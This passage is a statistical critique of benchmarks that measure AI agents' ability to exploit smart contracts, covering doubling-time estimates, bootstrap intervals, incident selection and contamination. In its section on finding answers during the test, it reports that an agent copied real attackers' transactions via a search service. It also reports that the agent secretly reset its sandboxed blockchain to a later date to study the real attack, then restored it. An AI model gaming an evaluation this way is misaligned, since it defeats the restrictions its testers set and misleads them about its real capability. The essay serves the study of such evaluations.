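A better interval would come from resampling the incidents as well as the models. The results form a table with a row for each model and a column for each incident. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) describes how to resample such a table by drawing rows and columns separately, at random with replacement, and keeping the cells where they meet. Adding up each model's revenue in the resampled table and refitting the line gives one new estimate, and repeating the process gives the interval. Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap reproduces the uncertainty of such a table exactly. Owen's version tends to overstate it somewhat, which is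 safer than understating it.

An invented example shows how much difference this can make. The same four models now get their revenue from 12 contracts. Eleven identical small contracts together bring the models, from oldest to newest, $10,000, $40,000, $160,000 and $160,000. Only the newest model exploits the twelfth contract, which brings it another $480,000. Each model's total is the same as before, so the bootstrap over pairs again gives 2.0 months with an interval of zero width.

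If we redraw the 12 contracts and keep the models fixed, the result depends only on how often the large contract appears, because the small ones are interchangeable. We can therefore calculate exactly what an endless simulation would give.

| Copies of the large contract | Share of redraws | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 2.9 months |
| 1 | 38% | 2.0 months |
| 2 | 19% | 1.8 months |
| 3 | 6% | 1.6 months |
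| 4 or more | 1% | 1.5 months or less |

The 90% interval now runs from 1.6 to 2.9 months. Redrawing the models as well widens it to 1.6 to 4.0 months. These numbers are not estimates for SCONE-bench, but the example is not especially extreme, because the large contract supplies 75% of the newest model's revenue, whereas FPC supplied about 95% of Opus 4.5's.

On the real data, the procedure would have trouble with the weakest models. The year's growth in the December study seems to start from a single successful theft worth about $5,000. A redraw of the 34 incidents would omit that theft 36% of the time, leaving the first model with no revenue, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The testers would then have to drop the model or assign it some minimum sum, and the choice would affect the slope.

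| What the testers redraw | Luck that the interval covers | Luck that it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of model and revenue | Which models they tested | Which incidents occurred |
| Incidents | Which of the recorded incidents occurred | Which models they tested, and incidents unlike any on record |
| Models and incidents | Both of these | Incidents unlike any on record |

A bootstrap can't fill the gap in the last row, because it only redraws incidents that have already happened. If the largest theft in a set is $26 million, no redraw will include one of $500 million. Redrawing also works badly when there are few independent sources to draw from. In Qiu's tests, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two code repositories, and never with one. Redrawing incidents would improve on the published intervals,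 but with 12 thefts the new intervals would probably still be too narrow.

### How long a heavy-tailed trend takes to establish

Researchers who study war have argued for years about a similar problem. Most wars are small, but a few are enormous. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) puts the median war between states since 1823 at 7,900 battle deaths and the Second World War at 16.6 million. Large wars have been rarer since 1945, and some scholars see a lasting trend toward peace.

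Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested whether chance could explain why large wars became less frequent after 1939. Ten large wars, meaning those in the top quarter by battle deaths, began between 1914 and 1939, or one every 2.7 years. Five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He simulated histories with no underlying change by giving each of the 95 recorded wars a size drawn at random from the historical record. In 62% of these histories, there was a period at least as long as 1940–2003 with no more than five large wars. If large wars continued at the slower rate, it would take another 100 years to rule out chance at the usual 5% level.

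Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, also found no trend in a longer record of 565 conflicts over two thousand years. They estimated that the true average death toll is at least 1.5 times the average in the record, because the worst possible wars are so rare that the record lacks them. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* describes claims of lasting trends as still controversial.

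Wars in different periods are different events, so a few large ones can create or hide a trend by themselves. But AI models tested on a benchmark face the same thefts, apart from the later cutoff for Opus 4.5. If all the models were equally skilled, a contract worth $100 million would raise all their totals and produce no growth. Large thefts can produce a trend only if some models succeed on them and others fail. Because the tail is heavy, a small difference in skill or a lucky run then leads to a large difference in revenue.

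### Is a several-hundred-fold rise too large to be noise?

A defender of the published figures can reply that these objections are minor. Revenue rose 740-fold in a year, or 9.5 doublings, and sampling error could not plausibly account for all of that rise.

The reply is right about the direction. The models of late 2025 were clearly much better at exploiting these contracts than those of a year earlier, and the success rates are enough to show this without the dollar figures. If the first model exploited one contract out of 34, which is the best guess from the published 2%, the Wilson interval for its success rate runs from about 0.5% to 15%. The interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 43% to 82%. Revenue also rises 40-fold even when FPC is removed.

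The growth rate is much less certain than the growth itself. It would take an error of 9.5 doublings to erase the growth, but only 4.2 to change the doubling time from 1.3 months to 2.3, and one contract can cause an error that large. Over a year, a doubling time of 1.3 months means a 600-fold rise, while 2.3 months means about a 40-fold one. Anyone using the figure to decide how soon defenders must act needs to know which rate is right, and 34 thefts aren't enough to determine that.

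A longer record would help, because an error of four doublings matters less in a rise of 30 doublings than in a rise of ten. But the newer models in the May estimate cover only six or seven doublings, and Truebit may account for two of them. The claim that growth sped up is weaker still, because it depends on the difference between two uncertain rates.

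## What the choice of measure and a logarithmic scale do to the answer

More incidents would make an estimated doubling time more precise, but the estimate also depends on what the testers count. The same attacks on the same contracts show much faster growth when measured in dollars than in number of successes.

### One year of results in four measures

Xiao and colleagues report a rise in exploit revenue over the year that amounts to 9.8 doublings, or one every 1.2 months. Over the same year, the success rate rose from 2% to 55.88%, which is log2(55.88/2) = 4.8 doublings, or one every 2.5 months. The final figure for each measure combines three models.

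The success rate can't double again, because twice 56% is 112%. On an exponential curve it would pass 100% in about nine weeks. Statisticians get around this by working with the odds, which are the number of successes per failure:

odds = p / (1 − p)

The odds of success are p/(1 − p), where p is the success rate. They equal 1 at a success rate of 50% and grow without limit as the rate approaches 100%. On a scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as a rise from 96% to 98%, because each roughly doubles the odds. METR's time-horizon formula also uses log-odds, which the logistic function σ converts into a probability. On SCONE-bench, the odds rose from 0.020 to 1.27, which is 6.0 doublings, or one every 2.0 months. Another year at that pace would bring the success rate to 98.7%.

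The owner of a smart contract might care more about the share of contracts that the models fail to exploit. That share fell from 98% to 44%, so it halved only 1.15 times.

| Measure | Start of the year | End of the year | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit revenue | $5,000 | $4.6 million | 9.8 | 1.2 months |
| Odds of success | 0.020 | 1.27 | 6.0 | 2.0 months |
| Success rate | 2% | 56% | 4.8 | 2.5 months |
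| Failure rate | 98% | 44% | 1.15 halvings | 10.4 months to halve |

Revenue grew fastest because it is the product of two growing quantities, the number of successful thefts and the average sum per theft. If the first model exploited one contract, successful thefts rose from 1 to 19, or 4.2 doublings. The average theft rose from $5,000 to about $242,000, or 5.6 doublings. More than half of the doublings in revenue come from larger thefts.

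### Doubling times of 1.9 and 6.8 months from the same data

The growth rate in METR's data also depends on the choice of measure. The skilled people METR paid to attempt its tasks sometimes failed. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses those failures to redefine the time horizon as the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, but it beat the testers on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours. Over the same period, the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months and the redefined horizon doubled every 1.9 months.

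The gap comes from the geometry of the fitted curves. In METR's model, the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of the task length t rises. Call the line for an AI model a − b × log t, and the line for people A − B × log t. They cross at

log t = (a − A) / (b − B)

People's success falls slowly as tasks get longer, with a slope B of 0.38. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the slope b was 0.58, and its line crossed the human line at 440 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5 b was 0.40, so the two lines were almost parallel and crossed at 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. METR's own figure for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes.

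The analysis warns against taking the 444 billion minutes literally. The human data behind it are weak because, METR thinks, its testers had too little incentive to finish long tasks. If people had succeeded on 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of the fitted 22%, Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon would have been 35.9 minutes, slightly shorter than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39.4.

Comparing models with people is reasonable, and arguably closer to what most readers want to know than a fixed 50%. But the resulting quantity becomes infinite when the two slopes match, so it has no stable doubling time. The 1.9 months is an average over a period in which the growth rate was rising.

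### Zeros, floors and ceilings

Testers have good reason to draw these trends on a logarithmic axis, because on an ordinary axis the newest model dwarfs everything before it. METR (2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, at about 12 hours. Measured in hours, that one upgrade was a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. On a logarithmic axis it was 1.3 doublings, which is easier to believe.

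A logarithmic axis cannot show zero. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a reanalysis that kept only METR's private tasks. Three early models, including GPT-2, had never succeeded on any of these tasks, so their time horizons were undefined and the analyst dropped those models.

How an analyst treats such a model can change the slope a great deal. In the earlier example, four invented models were released four months apart, and their revenue started at $10,000 and doubled every 2.0 months. Suppose the developer had also released a fifth model four months before the first, and it had no revenue.

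| Treatment of the model that took nothing | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Leave it out | 2.0 months |
| Enter $1,000 | 1.8 months |
| Enter $100 | 1.4 months |
| Enter $1 | 0.9 months |

The test gives no reason to prefer any of these.

A logarithmic scale also makes gains just above zero look large. On a logarithmic chart of the year of SCONE-bench results, half of the climb from $5,000 to $4.6 million lies below $152,000, about 3% of the final total. Small differences near zero also change growth estimates based on success rates. The doubling time is 2.8 months if the weakest model exploited one of the 34 contracts, and 3.7 months if it exploited two.

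At the other end of the scale, Mythos Preview's 12 successes and no failures on the 2026 set give it infinite odds. A common remedy is to add half a success and half a failure to every model's count. If Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 11 of the 12, this correction puts Mythos Preview 1.7 doublings ahead of it in odds, compared with 0.8 when measured in dollars. Adding a tenth instead of a half would put it 3.6 doublings ahead, so near this ceiling the result depends more on the correction than on the data.

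### Extending the line

Anyone can test an exponential fit by extending the line to see what totals it implies for later dates. At 1.3 months per doubling, or about 600-fold a year, the $4.6 million of late 2025 would become $2.8 billion by late 2026. At 0.7 months, or about 145,000-fold a year, Mythos Preview's $35 million would become about $5 trillion by April 2027.

According to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Gains 11.83% as Crypto Market Value Climbs to $1.71 Trillion*, all crypto assets together were worth $1.71 trillion on December 6, 2026. The faster line would pass that total in early March 2027 and go on to reach three times the value of everything there is to steal. The exact value of the market hardly matters here. *The Crypto Market Surpasses $3 Trillion* (Daodu, 2026) reported a total above $3 trillion less than three months before the December figure, and using $3 trillion instead delays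 the crossing by only about 17 days.

The line becomes implausible much sooner than that. At 0.7 months per doubling, revenue from 12 contracts would by the summer of 2026 have passed $1.1 billion, the total of all 541 thefts in CyberChainBench. By December it would have reached nearly $100 billion.

Neither SCONE-bench team projected the trend this far, and the extrapolation doesn't show that the fit was wrong for the months it covers. But growth at this rate has to slow within months, and a straight-line fit doesn't indicate when.

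### Why a short series fits several curves

A few noisy points can't distinguish a steady exponential from a curve that levels off or one that keeps accelerating.

Suppose that revenue follows an S-shaped logistic curve with a ceiling K. It starts out almost identical to an exponential E and then falls behind:

revenue = E / (1 + E/K)

When revenue reaches 10% of the ceiling, it is only 0.15 of a doubling below the exponential. At half the ceiling, it is one doubling below. Individual models may well scatter that far around the SCONE-bench trend, so revenue could be halfway to the ceiling without testers seeing a slowdown in the data.

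Acceleration is just as hard to see. If the growth rate rises steadily from r₁ to r₂ doublings per month over T months, the curve departs from a straight line between its endpoints by at most (r₂ − r₁) × T/8 doublings. If the doubling time falls from 1.1 months to 0.7, the growth rate rises from 0.91 to 1.43 doublings per month. The largest departure is then less than 0.8 of a doubling if the change takes a year, and about 0.3 if it takes four and a half months.

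METR's larger data set has much the same limitation. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalyzed it with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test takers' ability and question difficulty together. He modelled the growth of ability over time with four curves: a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon; a quadratic and a power law, which allow for acceleration; and a curve that levels off. All four fitted the data about equally well, and adding METR's older models didn't show which was right.

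Moss's forecasts differed widely on when models would reach a horizon of 125 years, a threshold that some forecasters use for the automation of programming. The straight line gave July 2032 on average, the quadratic gave December 2029, and the levelling curve almost never reached it. The straight line also gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. That interval holds only if growth is exponential. On the other three curves the doubling time changes from day to day, so there is no single figure to estimate.

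*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's published horizons. The curve is steepest at June 6, 2025, which would mean growth had already begun to slow. The fit minimized errors in minutes, so it gave the most weight to the longest horizons. METR's usual fit uses logarithms, which makes a twofold error count equally at any length. The paper calls a plateau plausible but not certain. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours, about two and a half times that of Opus 4.5, is evidence against a plateau by early 2026.

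### Equal multiples can be unequal gains

A straight line on a logarithmic chart suggests steady improvement only if each doubling is about as hard as the last. For time horizons, this depends on how a task's difficulty for AI models rises with the time people need to complete it.

METR's standard formula assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Oddly, this means a strictly better record can lower the estimated horizon. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Under the formula, success on very short tasks is almost certain, so a few failures there make the fitted curve slope more gently and cross 50% at a longer task length. When METR tried other reasonable curves, Opus 4.6's estimated horizon varied about 1.5-fold at 50% reliability and twofold at 80%.

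Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption. Using results from 26 models on 228 METR tasks, they estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, then fitted a flexible curve (a spline) relating difficulty to human time. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was only slightly harder for the models than a 2-minute one. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

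A steadily improving series of models would therefore cross the flat stretch quickly. Its time horizon would seem to grow rapidly and then slow down, even though the underlying improvement continued at the same pace.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their approach by predicting results on groups of tasks they had left out of the fit. Their curves did better than the straight-line version on all 12 scores, mostly because of models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. They also found that the models' estimated abilities, once rescaled, almost coincide with METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be better read as a record of ability than as a literal measurement in minutes.

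The flat stretch also matters for forecasts. Nguyen and Fithian point out that tasks longer than those in the current suite could produce another flat stretch or a steep one, and the existing data can't show which. SCONE-bench is even less informative, because a set of 12 or 34 thefts is too small to estimate such a curve.

### Are dollars a natural unit?

Some critics of AI benchmarks think the slope of a score over time means very little unless the score has natural units. Most tests are collections of problems, and the designer decides how many to include at each level of difficulty. The first model to master a level appears to leap ahead if the test has many problems at that level, and to take a small step if it has few. Changing the mix of problems may leave the order of the models the same, but it changes the size of the gaps between them, and a growth rate depends entirely on those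 gaps. On this view, a benchmark can rank models and record milestones, but it can't show whether progress is speeding up.

The argument is strongest against success rates and weaker against quantities that exist outside the test, such as time and money. Exploit revenue, the measure Xiao and colleagues argue for, is one of these quantities. It is already in dollars, so nobody has to decide how many points a theft should earn. A dollar is worth the same whichever contract it comes from, $2 million is twice $1 million, and zero means that the model took nothing.

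That reply works for measuring possible losses, because an insurer or a contract owner has good reason to count dollars. But dollars have the same defect as a collection of problems when used to measure skill, except that the contracts' customers set the weights instead of a test designer.

Imagine three contracts, one easy, one moderately hard and one very hard, and three models released six months apart. The first model can exploit only the easy contract, the second can also exploit the moderately hard one, and the third can exploit all three. Each model takes all the money in every contract it exploits.

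| Money in the easy, moderate and hard contracts | Revenue of the three models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000, $100,000, $1 million | $10,000, $110,000, $1.11 million | 1.8 months |
| $1 million, $100,000, $10,000 | $1 million, $1.1 million, $1.11 million | 80 months |

The models and the contracts' code are the same in both rows, but swapping the balances makes the doubling time 45 times as long. If the richest contracts also tended to be the hardest to exploit, real sets would resemble the first row, and revenue would at least rise consistently with skill. But Xiao and colleagues found almost no correlation between the money lost and the complexity of the code, so which row a small set resembles depends largely on chance. Similarly, METR reports that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and how often a model succeeded at it in SWE-Lancer, a test built from paid freelance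 programming jobs.

A dollar total also moves with the market, because the testers use the exchange rate on the day of each theft. This doesn't favour any model within one set, since the same rates apply to all the models, but it can matter a great deal when comparing sets. From late September to early December 2026, the total value of crypto assets fell by more than 40%, or 0.8 of a doubling. If a contract's holdings fell in line with the market, the same theft would have brought in 0.8 of a doubling less in December than in September, which is about a month of progress at the rate Xiao and colleagues published.

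Testers could average the share of each real theft that a model reproduces. This would remove the effect of the balances but still give a model credit for taking more of the exposed money. On that measure, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored almost the same on CyberChainBench, although their dollar totals were far apart.

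## Which incidents get into the set, and what other incident tests found

Every measure described so far depends on which thefts are in the set. The 34 and 12 thefts behind the SCONE-bench doubling times are far from a random sample of flaws in smart contracts. Each was included because a thief succeeded, someone noticed, volunteers reproduced the attack in code, and a panel of AI models judged that an AI agent could attempt it. Each also had to happen after a knowledge cutoff, which is only an approximate date.

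### How a filter affects the level and the slope

Filtering incidents can raise every model's score without changing the growth rate. Suppose that for each of the 34 thefts after March 2025 there was another that no model could attempt because it depended on a stolen private key. Including these would halve the combined success rate of the three leading models, from 56% to 28%. But it would also halve the weakest model's rate, so the rise from one success to 19 would still be 4.2 doublings, and the dollar totals wouldn't change.

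The filter changes the measured growth rate only if it removes thefts that at least one model can exploit. Growth looks faster if the filter removes thefts that every model can exploit, because those make up a larger share of a weak model's total, and slower if it removes thefts that only the newest models can exploit.

### From theft to test problem

Every theft in the set used a flaw that at least one attacker found and turned into money. This selection raises the scores, because the set leaves out sound contracts and flaws that no thief could exploit. It may also eventually make scores rise more slowly, since models get no credit for finding flaws that human thieves miss.

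Someone then has to notice the theft, and large thefts attract more attention than small ones. This bias raises dollar totals more than success rates. It could make the slope steeper or flatter, depending on whether only the newest models or all of them can exploit the large contracts.

Next, volunteers at DeFiHackLabs rewrite the attack as a runnable script. Huang and colleagues also used this catalogue for CyberChainBench, and cut its 690 scripts to 541 by removing duplicates and incidents they couldn't resolve. Nearly all the remaining attacks take place in a single transaction, because each script reproduces the attack in one test call. Attacks that unfold in stages, such as taking over the vote that governs an application, are missing. GPT-5.4, given the scripts, rated 42% of the 541 as easy, meaning an exploit takes less than half an hour to write, and only 11% as hard. Leaving out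 complicated attacks raises the measured level of capability, and it also lowers the measured growth rate if the newest models have their largest advantage on such attacks.

Many thefts probably never get into the set. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* took its 22 incidents from two other catalogues, ClaraHacks and the archive of the security firm BlockSec. All 22 happened between mid-February and March 8, 2026, about one a day. A study by Cheng and colleagues, which came out in late May, used only 12 thefts from DeFiHackLabs for the period after January 1.

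Xiao and colleagues' panel of AI models then removed thefts that relied on stolen keys or on deceiving people. Such thefts can be very large. Halborn's *Month in Review Top DeFi Hacks of January 2026* lists an estimated $30 million loss at Step Finance, probably through stolen keys, which is more than was lost in the Truebit theft that month. Leaving out these cases raises the success rate but doesn't change the slope, as long as no model could have stolen the keys. It also means that Mythos Preview's 12 successes out of 12 apply only to thefts that exploited flawed code, not to all thefts in early 2026.

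The panel also identified the flawed contract. A wrong address would make the problem impossible for every model, which lowers the level. Such mistakes may be common. Huang and colleagues used an AI model to label their incidents, then checked all 541 by hand and corrected 141 inconsistencies in the type of flaw or the name of the flawed function.

### A new period is a new exam

Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of the 20 contracts (65%) that thieves attacked after June 1, 2025. Under the same conditions, it exploited only four of the 14 (29%) attacked in the preceding three months, according to the original count that The Block reported.

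Chance would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time, so the later thefts may not have been easier. Contamination would have made the older thefts look easier, because they were more likely to be in the training data. But if two different models had produced these two scores, the gap would have looked like 1.2 doublings of progress, or about three months' worth at the pace of SCONE-bench success rates over the year.

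The kinds of theft may also change as attackers start using AI. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) cites Halborn's report of signs that the Balancer attacker had help from a language model. Protos' *Legacy DeFi platforms lose $27M as hacking spree continues into 2026* (2026) describes a series of attacks on old contracts, including Truebit's, and speculation that thieves were using AI to search forgotten code. Neither is strong evidence, but such a change would matter for growth rates.

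In a hypothetical set of 100 old contracts with flaws, model A can exploit 50, and its successor, model B, can exploit the same 50 and five more. Thieves run each model on every contract as soon as the model is released. By the time model B arrives, they have emptied the first 50, so the next thefts come from the other five. A test on those five thefts gives model A a score of zero and model B a perfect score, although model B can exploit only 10% more contracts than model A.

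New contracts with easy flaws would soften this effect, because both models could exploit them, but the general problem remains. Gervais and Zhou recognize this problem in their analysis of past attacks, which assumes that only defenders have their system. They note that attackers who also had it would behave differently, and the historical data would no longer apply.

### How firm is a knowledge cutoff?

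Xiao and colleagues treated every theft after March 1, 2025 as new to Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its training data continued until July 2025, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. The same page gives January 2025 as the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable.

Opus 4.5 has the same problem, because its training data run to August 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, and Xiao and colleagues counted thefts from June onwards. The most valuable was the theft from FPC on July 2, according to Verichains' *Burned by Design*. FPC supplied nearly all of the model's revenue, so the model would have had very little revenue if only thefts after August had been counted.

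Even so, Opus 4.5 may not have remembered the attack. Training data usually covers the last months before a cutoff thinly, because people are still writing about them. GPT-5 also exploited FPC, and it came out only five weeks after the theft, which left little time for the attack to enter its training data.

The 12 thefts of 2026 are even closer to the cutoff. Cheng and colleagues took January 1, 2026 as the latest cutoff, but Anthropic gives only the month, January 2026, for Claude Opus 4.7. The Defiant's *Truebit Hack Wipes Out TRU in First Major Exploit of 2026* (2026) dates the Truebit theft to January 8, and CertiK's *Makina Incident Analysis* dates the Makina theft to January 20. Before the month ended, Crowdfund Insider's *Major DeFi Vulnerability Exposed* (2026) had already reported a security firm's analysis of the Truebit flaw.

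These are the two contracts that separated the newest models from the others. Opus 4.7, whose training data may include reports of the Truebit theft, exploited the contract, while Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, whose training data end in August 2025, too early to include it, did not. Truebit could account for the whole apparent acceleration, so even slight contamination of the newest models would matter. The evidence for contamination is mixed, though, because Opus 4.7 failed in all eight attempts at makina, which was also in the news that January.

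Published cutoffs for the same model can differ by months. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's support page gives August 2025, while a later edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* puts the end of the training data in January 2026. OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm, used May 2025 in its review of another smart-contract benchmark. Developers may also add newer text in later stages of training. Testers can avoid most of these problems by counting only thefts that happened after a model's public release, but this leaves even fewer incidents.

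### Finding the answer during the test

A model can also look up a theft that was never in its training data. For a16z crypto's *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, Daejun Park and Matt Gleason gave an agent running GPT-5.4 a set of 20 past thefts on Ethereum in which attackers had manipulated prices. The agent produced working exploits for 10 of them, but it had used a blockchain search service to find the real attackers' transactions and copy their methods. When Park and Gleason blocked access to later data, the agent succeeded on only two.

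Even in the closed environment, an agent once reset its private copy of the blockchain to a later date, studied the real attack, and restored the original date before writing its exploit. Park and Gleason then blocked the commands that allowed this. SCONE-bench also gives models a private copy of the chain and the same family of tools, so its testers would need to check for similar gaps. A leak like this could raise scores and also make them appear to grow faster over time, because newer models are probably better at finding it.

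### Scores before and after 2025

Huang and colleagues looked for signs of contamination by dividing their 541 thefts into 455 from before 2025 and 86 from 2025 or later. In their detection task, the model gets a contract's address and has to name the flawed function and the type of flaw. Scores were 12 to 16 percentage points lower on the newer thefts. Opus 4.7 scored 36.3% on the older thefts and 20.9% on the newer ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 39.1% and 26.7%.

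In the exploit task, the model has 30 minutes to write a working attack, and its score is the average share of the real thief's profit that it captures. The drop was much smaller here, with Opus 4.7 falling from 44.9% to 38.8%. Drops in this task and a third task, repairing contracts, ranged from 2 to 6 points.

Huang and colleagues think that public discussion of older thefts helps models recognize a flaw more than it helps them write new code. That is plausible, but part of the difference has a simpler explanation. In the exploit task, the testers tell the model which function is flawed and what type of flaw it has. Those are the facts a model would be most likely to remember from a write-up, so remembering them gives no further advantage. SCONE-bench doesn't provide these hints, so contamination could affect its scores more than the drop of 2 to 6 points suggests.

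The exploit comparison is also imprecise. Opus 4.7's average of 42.3% over all 200 exploit tasks is consistent with a set containing all 86 newer thefts and 114 older ones. With groups of that size, the 95% interval around its six-point drop could extend 14 points in each direction, which includes both no drop and a drop of 20 points. The 15-point drop in detection has an interval of about 6 to 25 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

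It is less clear that contamination caused the drop in detection, because the newer thefts may have been harder to classify. Huang and colleagues also treat everything from 2025 onwards as later than every model's cutoff, but Opus 4.7's training data run to January 2026, so the 2025 thefts predate its cutoff. If those data covered some of the 2025 thefts, the drop understates how much contamination helped Opus 4.7 on the older ones.

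### Twenty-two thefts and no successful exploit

EVMbench, which OpenAI and two partners released in February 2026, tests models on 120 flaws from 40 smart contract audits. Its developers concluded that AI agents struggle mainly with finding flaws and can exploit them comparatively easily. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* disputes this. About 36 of the 40 audited projects predated August 2025, so the models' training data may have included the audit reports.

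The 22 incidents in the re-evaluation all happened after the release of every model it tested. Each incident had to involve a confirmed loss and a single serious flaw in the contract's logic, and the contract's source code had to be public or possible to reconstruct. Each agent received a copy of the blockchain as it stood one block before the real attack. The agent had six hours to make a net profit, with no hints about the flaw.

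Five agents each tried to exploit all 22 incidents, and none of the 110 attempts succeeded. The agents typically spent most of their time reading code and querying the blockchain without settling on a plan. Some gave up after repeated failures, or couldn't combine the loans, permissions and trades that a profitable attack required. In a separate detection test, the best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 incidents with a usable result (65%). All or nearly all of the agents recognized six of the flaws.

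Zero successes in 22 attempts still leave room for a modest success rate. An agent with a true success rate of p fails all 22 with probability (1 − p)²². Setting this to 2.5%, as in the Clopper-Pearson interval, gives

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/22) ≈ 0.15

Any single agent could therefore have a true success rate of up to about 15%. All five agents faced the same 22 incidents, so if those happened to be unusually hard, every agent would have done worse. That makes it a mistake to treat the 110 attempts as independent, which would lower the limit to about 3%.

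### Why did SCONE-bench give such different results?

Opus 4.5 exploited 65% of its 20 post-cutoff contracts in SCONE-bench, with an interval from 43% to 82%. Even the low end of that interval is far above the 15% limit, so chance differences between samples of similar incidents can't explain the conflict. Weaker models can't explain it either, because the re-evaluation included Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5.

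| | SCONE-bench (2025) | *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known model | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
| Source of incidents | DeFiHackLabs | ClaraHacks and BlockSec |
| Information supplied | Source code, balances, contract state and trading data | Access to the blockchain, no hints |
| Starting money | 1 million ether or BNB | Agents had to obtain the tokens they needed |
| Time limit | 60 minutes | 6 hours |
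| Attempts | Best of eight | Usually one |
| Requirement for success | Gain of at least 0.1 ether or BNB | Any net profit |
| Result | 13 of 20 | 0 of 22 |

The re-evaluation had a more generous time limit and profit requirement, so these can't be responsible. The other differences all favored the models in SCONE-bench.

The starting money may matter most. The million ether was worth about $3.1 billion at the January 2026 price. Real thieves rarely have that much, so they often use flash loans, which they take out and repay within a single transaction. The FPC thief borrowed 23 million USDT, a token worth about a dollar, this way. A model with billions of dollars can distort prices with its own money and skip the loan. Flash loans were among the steps that the agents in the re-evaluation had trouble combining.

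The number of attempts also matters. If Opus 4.5 had the same chance of success on every contract and every attempt, it would need only a 12% success rate per attempt to reach 65% over eight attempts, which is within the 15% limit. But some contracts are much easier than others, so Opus 4.5's average success rate on a single attempt was almost certainly higher. Gervais and Zhou's best model, o3-pro, exploited 18 of 36 contracts in its first run and 23 after a second, so most of its final successes came in the first run.

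Incident selection may also explain part of the gap. Each SCONE-bench theft comes with a script proving that it can be reproduced, and an AI panel had judged it to be within an agent's abilities. Yet all five agents in the re-evaluation failed even on the flaws that nearly every agent recognized in the detection test, which suggests that the test conditions had a large effect on the result. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* notes that its conditions were stricter than EVMbench's and that 22 incidents give limited statistical power. Running one model on the same 22 incidents, with and without the starting money and the extra attempts, would show how much of the gap each explains.

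### Other small sets

The choice of incidents can affect a success rate, as in Gervais and Zhou's tests of six models. They took 27 thefts from VERITE, an existing benchmark, and added nine with complete records and good documentation. Between them, the models exploited all nine additions but only 17 of the 27 thefts from VERITE. If the additions were no easier than the rest, all nine would be among the 26 successes only about 3% of the time. Well-documented thefts may be simpler, or models may be more likely to have read about them.

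Five of the thefts, all from the nine additions, happened around or after June 2024, the stated cutoff of o3 and o3-pro. o3-pro exploited four of them and o3 exploited three. o3-pro did no worse on these than on the older thefts, where it exploited 19 out of 31, and Gervais and Zhou take such successes as a sign that the models can handle unfamiliar flaws. But the interval for four out of five runs from 38% to 96%, and two of the five thefts took place in June 2024. Like Xiao and colleagues, Gervais and Zhou gave their models a large amount of starting money, at least 100,000 units of the chain's currency, so that the models wouldn't need flash loans.

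Park and Gleason's 20 thefts show how much the type of flaw matters, although they were not a post-cutoff set. They chose price manipulation, which usually takes several coordinated steps, and GPT-5.4 exploited only 10% of the thefts in the closed environment. On CyberChainBench, whose thefts cover five types of flaw, the same model captured an average of 43% of the real thieves' profits. The type of flaw can't account for the whole gap, because CyberChainBench also gave the model the name of the flawed function and the two scores measure different things. Gervais and Zhou similarly found good results on missing access controls and much weaker ones on attacks that manipulate trading pools.

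GPT-5.4's success rate rose to 70% when the testers gave it detailed guidance drawn from the same 20 thefts. It had identified the central flaw in every case where it failed. Sometimes it missed a step, such as borrowing repeatedly to multiply the gain, and sometimes it had the right plan but wrongly calculated that the plan would be unprofitable. It also kept trying for longer, and succeeded more often, after the testers lowered the required profit from $10,000 to $100.

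### What the sets have in common, and where they differ

Like *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Park and Gleason found that agents recognized many flaws they couldn't turn into money. The two tests used different thefts and different models. Because the teams selected their incidents separately, the finding is unlikely to come from either selection alone, though both tests withheld help that SCONE-bench provides.

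Success rates differ widely between the sets. Cheng and colleagues report 12 successes out of 12 and the re-evaluation reports none out of 22, for models that came out within about two months of each other. Some of that gap may be real progress, since Mythos Preview was clearly stronger than the models in the re-evaluation, but no one can tell how much until the same model has been tested on both sets under the same conditions. The success rate on one incident set is therefore weak evidence about the rate on another.

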